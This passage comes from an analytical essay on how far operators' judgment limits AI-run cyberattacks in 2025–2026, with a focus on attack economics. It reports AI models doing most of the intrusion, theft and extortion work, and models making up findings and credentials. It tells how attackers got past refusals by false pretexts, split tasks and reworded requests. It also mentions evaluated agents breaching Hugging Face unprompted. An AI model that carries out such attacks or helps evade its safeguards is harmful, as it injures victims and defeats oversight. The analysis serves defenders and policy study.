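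The approvals also don't prove that the AI needed a person. Breaking into a foreign government's computers can cause a diplomatic crisis, so an intelligence service has reason to keep control of these decisions even if its AI has excellent judgment. Human hackers on its staff would probably need permission too. Graham told Congress that the attack "fundamentally required" a person at various decision points, and listed this among the attack's limitations. Graham's evidence was that the models asked for approval before going on, but they would also do that if the operators had set them up to ask. Finding out what the operators' judgment added would require comparing this campaign with a similar one in which the AI made the decisions.

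So the campaign is good evidence that an operator and an AI can split the work of an operation and get results, but much weaker evidence that the operation worked because of the operator's judgment.

### Decisions that stayed with the AI

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claim, which Graham testified slowed them down and made the operation less effective.

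These two mistakes call for different kinds of help. A credential can be tested, so a better system might have made the AI confirm that it worked before reporting success. Deciding whether a document is a secret worth having takes judgment, because it depends on what other people already know and what the intelligence service wants. An expert might see at once that the "discovery" had been public for years, but an operator who didn't know the field might pass it on to a superior.

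The operators also had the AI sort the stolen data by intelligence value, and Anthropic says it did so without needing human analysts. This sorting takes open-ended judgment, and it is odd that the operators delegated it, since they presumably knew what their employer wanted. They probably did so because there was too much to read. People kept the final say, but someone choosing from a list sorted by an AI will probably not spend long on the items at the bottom. In the timed database example, Claude also seems to have copied the data before anyone approved anything, so the person approving may have decided only what the group kept.

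People and Claude also divided the choice of targets. People chose the organisations, but once inside, Claude picked out the systems that seemed most valuable and worked out where to go next. In a later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe the AI as making "real-time decisions about what to do and what data to collect". They gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100. The group used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattack methods, about as many as each of dozens of attackers they rated medium risk. It stood out because it had the AI link the stages of an attack and run them.

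"Four to six decision points" therefore counts only the decisions that reached a person. The operation involved many more judgment calls, including some that looked like technical details and that the AI made on its own. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the attempts failed. GTG-1002 may have lost some targets through bad choices of this kind, or the targets may have been well defended.

Poor decisions can even reveal that an attacker is using AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that another group, which it believed to be linked to China, was using language models. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity based this on the overall pattern of evidence, including the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and the "nonsensical decisions made" in them. A careful human reviewer would presumably have caught some of those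 decisions.

### The extortion case

Earlier in 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) reports that the scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher.

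In November, Anthropic contrasted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign with the earlier extortion case. It wrote that people in the extortion case were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". In the espionage campaign, people stepped in much less often, even though the attack was larger.

Anthropic's own account from August casts doubt on this contrast. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions, with preferred methods and a scheme for ranking victims, but Anthropic describes them as only a guide. It says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the threats to frighten each victim. Claude used the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. It also drew up "profit plans" comparing ways to make money from the same theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data, or going after individuals named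 in it. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

Both descriptions could be right, because one is about how often a person stepped in and the other is about what the AI decided. How closely a person directs an AI doesn't determine how much of the strategy they supply. The extortionist seems to have spent more time at the keyboard but left some of the most important choices to the AI. GTG-1002's operators stepped in for a few minutes at a time, but they decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to keep.

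Extortion of this kind also requires less judgment than espionage. The criminal looked for vulnerable organisations, so he or she didn't need to work out which one was most worth attacking. If Claude demanded far too much from one victim, the criminal could still get money from the other sixteen, while a spy who wants one particular secret can't make up for a bad choice by stealing from somebody else. But Anthropic reports only what the criminal demanded, not whether anyone paid, so it's impossible to tell how good Claude's strategic decisions were.

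### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Outside researchers criticized the November report almost immediately. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some called it "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident.

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Security consultant Kostas T, quoted in The Stack, complained that Anthropic hadn't published a single indicator of compromise, a trace that other organisations could look for on their own networks. A specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that Anthropic hadn't named the attackers' tools or described what they took, and that readers could verify very little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

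The complaint about evidence is fair, because nobody outside Anthropic could check the division of labor from what it published. The company also had an interest in the story, which made its product look both dangerous and impressive. But it was admitting that spies had misused that product for up to two weeks before it noticed, which it seems unlikely to have invented. Graham's testimony added some detail, and lying to Congress is a crime, but he spoke for the same company and probably relied on the same investigation.

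Sources use the figure of 80% to 90% for different things. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, it refers to tactical operations in the full report but to the whole campaign on Anthropic's web page. Graham used it in two more ways, for the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated and for the share of the work that "previously required humans to do". These shares could easily differ. For example, if choosing the right 30 organisations took a team of analysts six months, the AI might have done 90% of the tactical work but only a small fraction of all the work.

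Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and it took in far more data than it wrote out. This is good evidence that no person was typing each command. But it can't establish the AI's percentage of the effort, because a record of requests doesn't include the hours people spent thinking or talking. The estimate also isn't a simple count, because a handful of human decisions among thousands of requests would put the AI's share well above 99%.

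Anthropic's web page also got the speed wrong at first, giving it as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day, but Technology Magazine was still printing the wrong figure in January 2026. The corrected rate is perhaps a thousand times lower but still too fast for human hackers, so the mistake hurts Anthropic's credibility more than its argument.

The 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did, and Anthropic never claimed that Claude succeeded that often. Some critics doubted that AI could do the work at all. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everybody else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. The attackers got plenty of nonsense too, so they had to check everything. They avoided refusals by lying about who they were and splitting the work into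 pieces that looked harmless.

The low success rate is a better objection. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the view that a few successes among dozens of attempts don't fit Anthropic's grand description. Those results don't suggest that Claude was as good as ten skilled hackers. But we can't tell whether a handful out of 30 is bad without knowing how often the same group succeeds against such targets when it uses only people. An attacker may also find that rate acceptable if each attempt takes a few minutes of somebody's attention.

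Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence was more moderate. According to PC Gamer, he accepted that AI speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labor costs, but denied that it meaningfully changes the threat. His view is close to what the argument about misuse would lead us to expect, which is that people with the same aims as before get their technical work done more cheaply. Whether that is a meaningful change depends mostly on how much the cost of that work had been holding them back.

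Anthropic ran Claude on its own systems, so it could see what the operators asked for, what Claude did next and when somebody approved a step. It couldn't see how the operators chose the 30 organisations, how long they discussed a decision before telling Claude to continue, or what they did with other software. It also couldn't see the work of the other teams that apparently took over access after the first intrusions. Each of these gaps leaves out human work, so the estimate of 10% to 20% for the human share is more likely to be too low than too high.

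Graham testified that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays. Graham offered this as evidence of who they were. It also suggests that the operation depended on people being at work, although it doesn't show how much they did.

### Later attacks

In early 2026, the standard view was still that AI needed people to carry out cyberattacks. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks by themselves. They lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* quotes the same report as finding no known case of a fully autonomous attack. That finding became outdated in July 2026,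 when AI agents undergoing evaluation breached the company Hugging Face from start to finish, as *BlueSTAR (2026)* recounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI took. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, although it gives no overall figures for how much misuse Anthropic detects.

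In one of the new cases, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers gave Claude broad objectives and, when an approach failed, told it to keep trying others until one worked (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). Trial and error suits this work because it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt to access data has succeeded.

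Anthropic adds that such operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered, or how to find the valuable information there, and left the specifics to the AI. They can't have supplied much judgment about those specifics, but they chose the aim, the victims and what to do with the proceeds, which was apparently enough for theft on this scale.

A group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence had AI agents run much of an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' standing instructions. Counting approvals would reveal very little of the human judgment in such an operation, because the operator had put it into the instructions beforehand.

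Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the attackers still used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance to write malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between systems inside a network they had already entered, where an AI has to adapt to what it finds.

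## Does the need for human attention limit the harm?

One person can direct only so many operations at once. If every target requires a few decisions from an operator, weak AI judgment could limit how many victims each operator reaches, even if it doesn't stop the operator from harming any particular one. This is the best argument for relying on the judgment gap, because it holds even if operators can supply good judgment and depends only on how much time they have.

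### One operator's working day

In the 2025 espionage campaign, the two human reviews that Anthropic timed took a total of 7 to 30 minutes per target. That suggests a rough limit of 16 to 68 targets for a person who did nothing else for eight hours.

That is an upper bound. The operators also had to choose the organisations, talk Claude into cooperating, check its false claims and approve the use of stolen credentials, and Anthropic gives no times for any of this. Its overall estimate that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort leads to lower numbers. Claude worked for three to ten hours in the two timed examples combined. If "effort" means hours, the human share is as follows.

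| Assumption | Human time per target | Targets in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| People did only the two timed reviews | 7 to 30 minutes | 16 to 68 |
| People did 10% of the work | 20 to 67 minutes | 7 to 24 |
| People did 20% of the work | 45 to 150 minutes | 3 to 10 |

The lower two rows are uncertain because Anthropic's percentages aren't based on recorded hours. All three rows also describe an operator who never waits for the AI or loses track when switching targets.

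The need for human attention doesn't seem to explain why the group attacked only about 30 organisations. Even at two and a half hours each, 30 targets would take 75 hours, which is less than two weeks' work for one person, and a state intelligence service could presumably assign more people. More likely, the group had a list of about 30 organisations it cared about.

Hiring more operators would raise the limit in the first row, but a faster AI wouldn't, because the limit doesn't depend on how long Claude works. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a hundred operators could cover about 300 targets a day, so the limit matters much less to a government than to a criminal working alone.

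An operator can also spend less time on each target. Cutting each review from 30 minutes to 7 lets the operator handle about four times as many targets, which produces more successes unless the hasty approvals reduce the success rate to less than about a quarter of what it was. A thief who will take money from anyone would probably gain from this, but a spy who wants one ministry's letters wouldn't, because the extra targets are worth nothing to the spy.

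The biggest saving comes from making a decision once for all the targets. Suppose an operator has *T* hours, spends *s* of them setting up the operation, and then spends *r* hours on each target. The number of targets is

N = (T − s) / r

An operator who does no set-up and spends half an hour on each target can cover 80 targets in a 40-hour week. An operator who spends half the week on set-up and then one minute on each target can cover 1,200. As *r* approaches zero, the operator's time stops being a limit, leaving only the price of computing and the supply of targets. The attacks of 2026 moved far in that direction.

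### Decisions made in advance

In September 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, described a credential theft that took less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a criminal, probably after money, first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then gave a set of AI agents written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials and dealt with problems as they arose, without an operator.

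These thefts didn't need individual approval, which would have taken a person more than 33 hours for 2,000 credentials at a minute each. A thief doesn't have to decide whether a password is interesting before taking it. The criminal had already made the decisions that required judgment by choosing where to start and what to collect.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected criminals to move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". If he is right, attackers have a reason besides saving effort to remove human approvals, because an attack that waits an hour for its operator's approval gives defenders another hour to respond.

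In October, Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher at NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agents break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks. The hacker's instructions were only a few sentences long, at fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign's computing cost about $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per attempt.

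Putting all 1,200 sites through both of the reviews that Anthropic timed would have taken between 140 and 600 hours. A supervised campaign would have needed less time, since most attempts failed and would never have reached the second review. Still, the hacker seems to have spent only a tiny fraction of that time.

Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), the original report on the campaign, explains how the hacker avoided choosing the victims one by one. Cairn is a freely available system for coordinating AI agents, and the hacker appears to have fed it tasks automatically. A typical task covered a batch of online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic in a certain range. Software had already confirmed that each shop took orders.

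Somebody had to decide that medium-sized shops in four rich countries were worth attacking, which takes a little judgment. After that, software could apply a rule to check whether a particular site belonged on the list. A spy can't write a similar rule for which documents are worth stealing, or at least not one that software can apply as reliably.

The hacker may not have worked alone. Reuters describes one person, while Fagerland writes of a "group" whose activity he traced across 14 control panels. If a dozen people were involved, each accounted for about 100 sites instead of 1,200. Cairn also lets an operator add hints while the agents are working, so the operator may have contributed more than the instructions. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters", a role that takes some attention.

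It's also unclear how much the hacker gained. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, if any. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information, Deere had no indication that they had accessed anything sensitive, and the Cummins site belonged to an outside vendor. Companies have reason to play down a breach, but these accounts fit agents that look for any way in, wherever it leads. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems, to make money from later. If so, the hacker had put off much of the difficult work.

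Other such sprees have clearly done damage. In one that the security firm Gambit documented in September, attackers using AI agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records, according to Claims Journal. Stolen card records suit an inattentive operator because they are much alike and nobody has to read them to know what they are for.

### exploit_agent

On November 16, the next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the system carried out the first cyberattack run by AI with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

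Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system used several AI models, some commercial and others running on the operator's own machines. It watched for security fixes to popular web software, worked out what was wrong with the older versions, and attacked sites that hadn't yet installed the fix. The server also held victims' data, so at least some attacks succeeded. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google hasn't revealed how many organisations the system breached. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate its success rate or compare it with that of human attackers.

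"Without a person at any stage" covers the period from the publication of a fix to the break-in. People had made several decisions before that:

- Somebody decided to attack web software whose flaws were already public, instead of searching for unknown ones. Google thinks this may be the more efficient choice for attackers using AI, because a fix leaves only a limited amount of material to examine.
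- Somebody apparently chose a kind of victim. The data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, and a system that attacked every vulnerable site it could find would probably have produced a more mixed collection.
- Somebody planned for what would happen after a break-in. The server held programs for exploring a victim's systems and keeping access to them, and one of these removed tools that rival attackers had left behind.
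- Somebody supplied the accounts that gave the system access to AI models, and presumably paid for them.

Google only inferred from the data how the victims were chosen, and the pattern could instead have come from a list of sites that the operator bought or from the particular software under attack. It is also unclear whether the AI or a person ran the programs for use after a break-in.

The settings file contains a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the keys for those AI accounts "right here, not in the chat", as quoted in Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The comment is part of Google's evidence that the operator spoke Russian. It also sounds a lot like an AI coding assistant giving instructions to its user. If an assistant did write it, the operator may have needed little technical skill to build the system, and may have contributed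 little beyond wanting it built and saying what it was for.

Whether exploit_agent was the first of its kind depends on what counts as the same kind. Fagerland had already said in October that the agents he watched could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. AI agents had also breached Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee says more narrowly that exploit_agent was the first case Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a weakness, writing a program to exploit it, and using that program to get into organisations.

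Attacks that run without a human operator are much older than AI agents. Computer worms have spread from machine to machine by themselves since the 1980s, but a worm could use only the weaknesses its author had programmed it to use. Once the machines' owners fixed those weaknesses, the worm stopped spreading until someone with the right skills wrote a new one. Each new fix gives exploit_agent something else to try, so the system saves an expert's attention as well as an operator's.

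The main drawback was a loss of stealth. Google found that agents acting without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes systems like exploit_agent easier to detect. An attacker who wants to get in, take something and leave may not mind, as long as the defenders notice too late. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Being caught at one site matters little to such an attacker when there are hundreds of others to target.

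### Replacing judgment with volume

In the hypothetical operation with 40 technical steps and 5 judgment calls, the operator's judgment made success about 19 times as likely. The operator can attend to only 16 to 68 targets in a shift, so an AI working alone would get about as many successes as the operator and AI together if it attacked 19 times as many targets, or roughly 300 to 1,300. The October campaign attacked 1,200, although it took three weeks.

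For an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are, poor judgment therefore just raises the cost of each success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. At $4 per attempt and a success rate of about 8%, the October hacker paid about $50 per break-in. If better judgment had tripled the success rate, each break-in would have cost about $17, and the hacker would have needed only about 400 attempts to breach 100 companies. An operator might reasonably decide that this improvement isn't worth even half an hour of work per site.

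The attacker can be just as wasteful with technical work. Otto reports that after developers fixed two flaws in a widely used programming language on October 21, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Studying each one would waste a lot of a person's time, but an attacker can try them all, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has succeeded.

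Choosing victims can become just as mechanical. In August, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations that used the same Australian program for managing printers, and Information Age reports that AI had helped to compile the list of targets. Using the program was reason enough to be attacked, so the attackers didn't need to know what each organisation did.

Attacking more organisations helps only up to a point. Each flaw affects a limited number of them, and that number shrinks as they install the fix. A noisy campaign also alerts organisations it hasn't reached yet. And an operator who doesn't have time to exploit 100 break-ins gains little from having 100 instead of five, so some of the need for human attention moves to the end of the operation.

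The demand may be much smaller by then, though. An operator who chooses carefully among 1,200 possible victims has to think about all of them, while one who attacks all 1,200 first has to think only about the 100 or so where the agents got in. If each takes the 5 to 20 minutes that the spies of 2025 spent reviewing what to take, the work would take about 8 to 33 hours. Attacking many targets can therefore reduce the judgment needed even when operators care which victims they get, as long as several would do.

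### When one particular victim matters

None of this helps an attacker who needs one particular victim. An attacker with an 8% success rate who targets 1,200 organisations will break into about 100 of them, but one who needs to get into a specific ministry will fail 92% of the time. Trying again may not help much, since the AI will tend to repeat its mistakes and the ministry will be on guard.

Persistence can make up for some of this. Claims Journal reports that at one large company, the agents in the October campaign found no weakness in the main public application, so they looked for related systems and eventually got in through one of those. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said that coming up with such a solution wasn't straightforward. But the agents could tell at each step whether they had got any further, and nothing suggests that they tried to avoid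 notice, so they could keep going through hours of failed attempts.

Secrecy removes that kind of feedback. Suppose a spy wants to read an organisation's messages for a year. The spy can easily test whether the access still works, but can't test whether anyone has noticed it, because a sensible defender who finds an intruder may keep quiet and watch. The right decision on most days is to do nothing, but occasionally something valuable comes within reach, and the spy has to weigh taking it against the risk of losing access to everything else. An AI can't learn to make that decision by trying it 50 times on the same victim, since the first serious mistake may end the operation.

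The same goes for attacks that depend on timing. If a saboteur wants a particular hospital's systems to fail during an emergency, breaking in six months early helps only if nobody discovers it, and breaking into a different hospital doesn't help.

Attackers who choose particular victims do seem to supervise AI more closely. According to Riley, several attackers have used systems like Cairn to automate single steps of an intrusion, including one who used Cairn against a target in the American aerospace industry. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets. He also thinks AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups would once have needed a specialist to do.

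If that is right, the need for attention protects people from a fairly narrow set of attacks. A state that wants 30 particular victims has enough people to attend to all of them, and a criminal who wants any 100 victims doesn't have to attend to each one. The limit matters most to a small group that wants to attack many chosen victims patiently and in secret, because it lacks the staff to supervise the AI and can't risk letting it make mistakes.

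Even that protection may not last. If the noise comes from how operators currently set up their agents, better instructions might reduce it. The group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence was already spying largely through standing instructions. Anthropic's account doesn't show how much secrecy the group gave up by working that way, or how much it would have achieved with closer supervision.

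The evidence about noise also comes from careless attackers. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Fagerland could watch the October campaign because its operator had left the control panels open. He saw no obvious sign of state hackers among the 20 or so malicious panels he found, but he assumes that states know how to secure theirs. An operator that careful might also have told the agents to work slowly and quietly, and Google and Fagerland probably wouldn't have found the agents' work in the same way.

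## Do the people who would misuse AI have the judgment it needs?

The careless attackers of 2026 did plenty of harm, but most of them couldn't be trusted with a complicated plan. The argument about misuse holds only if the operator's judgment is good enough for the operation, which depends on the aim as well as the person. Someone who wants to embarrass a company has to make fewer good decisions than someone who wants to rob it and keep the money, and far fewer than a government that wants to sabotage a guarded factory without starting a war.

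The people who might misuse AI fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | What it already has | What AI adds | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Planners, analysts, programmers and time | Speed and volume | Very little |
| Organised criminals | Experience of which victims pay, and contacts who sell missing skills | Cheaper technical work and fewer people to pay | Patience and secrecy |
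| Skilled individuals | Deep knowledge of one field | The labor of a team | Competence outside that field |
| Novices | A motive and free time | Nearly all the technical work and some of the planning | A sense of what to ask for, how to hide and how to profit |

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew up a similar list to estimate how much AI would help each kind of attacker. It ranked attackers by capability, from highly capable states through organised crime to less-skilled hackers for hire. If the argument is right, people who plan well but can't program gain the most from AI, and they have no obvious place in a single ranking.

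### States

Most accounts attribute Stuxnet, which security firms discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel. The planners spent years preparing. They had to learn how one Iranian plant arranged its centrifuges, get the program into a site with no internet connection, and decide how much damage to do. They chose to wear the centrifuges out gradually, so that the staff would blame faulty parts, rather than wreck them all at once and reveal the attack. They had no quick way to test this choice.

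An AI from 2026 could probably have done much of the programming. But the two governments already employed programmers, so the AI would have saved them time and money without giving them a new ability. Even their judgment had limits, since the program spread far beyond the plant and outsiders found and analyzed it.

In 2025 the NCSC predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other attackers to rely on models they could buy or download. The prediction may still hold for the most advanced work, but the suspected Chinese and Russian state groups that Anthropic caught were also using a commercial model.

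The Russian group stood out because it knew what it wanted. Anthropic reports that the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system functioned. Somebody had to understand the war in Ukraine to see that this was worth several days, and an intelligence service employs people who do.

### Criminals who buy the skills they lack

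Criminals who couldn't program paid others to do the technical work long before AI agents existed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this market developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few skilled hackers built their own tools. Later hackers sold tools to people who couldn't build them, then sold help with using the tools, and eventually found it more profitable to sell the finished service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems and selling access, while others rent out networks of hijacked machines. Hughes and colleagues think that technical skill now matters little to the economics of cybercrime, though hackers still admire it.

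Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls the 2016 breach of the ride company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to find out which of a list of leaked credentials still worked, and ended up with more than 100,000 that did. They looked up which organisations these gave access to, sorted them by the popularity of their websites, and attacked the one at the top. They could hire someone for the technical work and choose a target with a spreadsheet, but they weren't careful enough to avoid arrest. The police caught them after they had used only one other set of credentials.

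For people like this, the uplift from AI is only the difference between the AI and the programmer they would otherwise have hired. In the hypothetical operation with 40 technical steps, the uplift falls from a factor of 45 to about 2 if the operator can hire someone who gets 97% of the steps right. The AI is still cheaper than a programmer, who may also want a share of the proceeds.

A business that works is harder to buy. Hughes and colleagues describe the dull parts of cybercrime, such as administration, managing customers and getting the money out, as a key obstacle to growth. They read 3,202 threads from underground forums, mostly from before 2026, and a further sample of 575 that ran to July 2026. In the later discussions, people often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others said prices for software work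 were falling, which makes sense if everyone can produce a program.

Hughes and colleagues left out states and serious organised crime, and they acknowledge that people who use AI effectively may have less reason to post about it. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters did much better than the people on the forums. According to Anthropic, they took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. But they weren't especially prudent, as one of them exposed parts of his or her own infrastructure and ran a shop for stolen card details under a web address that imitated the French national police.

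### People who know one field well

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of AI session logs and other files that attackers had left behind. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI, mostly closed commercial models.

One of the people Talos studied is close to the ideal example of a misuser who supplies the strategy and leaves the technical work to AI. He ran a bulk-mail operation with tens of millions of addresses. Talos rated him intermediate to advanced at handling mail but novice to intermediate at programming, and concluded that AI had significantly expanded what he could do. He supplied several of the main design ideas and left the rest to the AI, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". He also knew enough about mail to distrust a report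 that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived.

The result was still mediocre. The operator's good judgment about mail made up for only some of his ignorance about software. The system queued far more mail than it could deliver, its reports contradicted one another, and Gmail began to limit its messages. The AI spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. The operator could see that something was wrong but showed little interest in reading the code, so he had to keep telling the AI to look again.

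Political commitment can also provide some of the judgment. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine for exposing personal details. To choose those victims, the activist needed only strong views and knowledge of who was on the other side. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn minor activists into serious threats, but it doesn't establish how skilled this activist was beforehand. The activist also had custom tools as well as Claude.

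Other skilled people had the opposite mix. Anthropic identified two undergraduates at a Chinese university among the operators of an espionage campaign that targeted roughly 50 organisations. Their AI agents kept looking for new software flaws while the operators were away, and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. The operators surveyed foreign governments but did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China. That seems reckless for people the Chinese police could easily arrest, unless someone in authority had approved it.

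### The novice who breached 14 companies

The most detailed record of a beginner using AI agents is OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026. It draws on more than 1,000 sessions in which one attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a limited extent, OpenAI's Codex. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation behind the best then available.

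The attacker needed almost no judgment to break in. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he preferred vague instructions such as "recon this" and left Claude to work out the rest. He said the companies had authorised him to test their security. Across all the sessions, Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one, and he usually got what he wanted by rewording them.

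Deciding which victims were worth pursuing takes more judgment, and he delegated that too. Claude ranked several of the companies by how much ransom their data might bring, in a report titled "Goldmine". Nobody knows whether the ranking was any good, because the logs contain no evidence that he ever made money from the data. He also tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. The theft may have failed for technical reasons, so it isn't strong evidence of poor judgment.

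His attempts to stay hidden are much better evidence of his judgment, because he made mistakes that a cautious teenager might have avoided. He ran the agents from a working directory on someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the whole directory and gave it to OALABS. He had also asked the same copy of Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

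But the mistakes harmed the attacker more than they helped his victims. By the time anyone read the logs, he had already been inside the 14 companies. If he earned nothing, he may give up, which would protect his future targets. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage would not have needed to profit, and one who didn't mind going to prison would have had little reason to hide.

Like the October campaign, the case came to light only because the attacker was careless, so more careful beginners may have gone unnoticed.

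### Does AI help the unskilled or the skilled?

Anthropic's report of September 2026 contains the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Talos concluded that an actor's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps, and Hughes and colleagues found that coding tools did little for beginners. These claims are hard to reconcile, but some of the disagreement arises because each group studied different cases. Anthropic wrote about the most notable attackers it caught, Talos about people who left their files exposed, and Hughes and colleagues about people who talk on forums.

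They also counted different things as success. Anthropic emphasises the number of victims and the amount of data stolen. Hughes and colleagues were more interested in whether people could use AI to build a working criminal business. The novice did well by the first standard and, as far as anyone knows, badly by the second. AI has probably greatly reduced the skill needed to break into poorly defended companies, but has done much less to reduce the skill needed to gain anything from it.

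Talos understates the obstacles to misuse. Discussing the AI agents that breached Hugging Face, it wrote that malicious intent was "the only missing ingredient". But its own cases include malicious people who got poor results because they couldn't tell good work from bad.

### Why rarity is only part of the answer

Most of these attackers wanted money, secrets or political advantage. People who want to kill thousands are much rarer, and those who can also plan well are rarer still. Good planners usually have better options. One of the Chinese students, for example, had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. On this view, almost everyone with the worst intentions is a poor planner, and an AI with poor judgment will quickly carry out their bad plans because it can't correct them.

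This objection is probably right that the dangerous group is small, but AI could still make it many times larger. Suppose 10,000 people want to do something terrible, and 1% of them, or 100 people, have the judgment to plan it. If only one of those 100 also has the technical skill, an AI that did all the technical work would raise the number who could do it from one to 100. If 50 of them already had the skill or could hire it, the same AI would only double the number.

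The number of good planners limits how much AI can increase misuse, and the increase depends on how many of them already have technical help. Many in cybercrime do, because they can buy most of what they lack. The increase could be much larger for harms where no such market exists. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had to recruit its own scientists.

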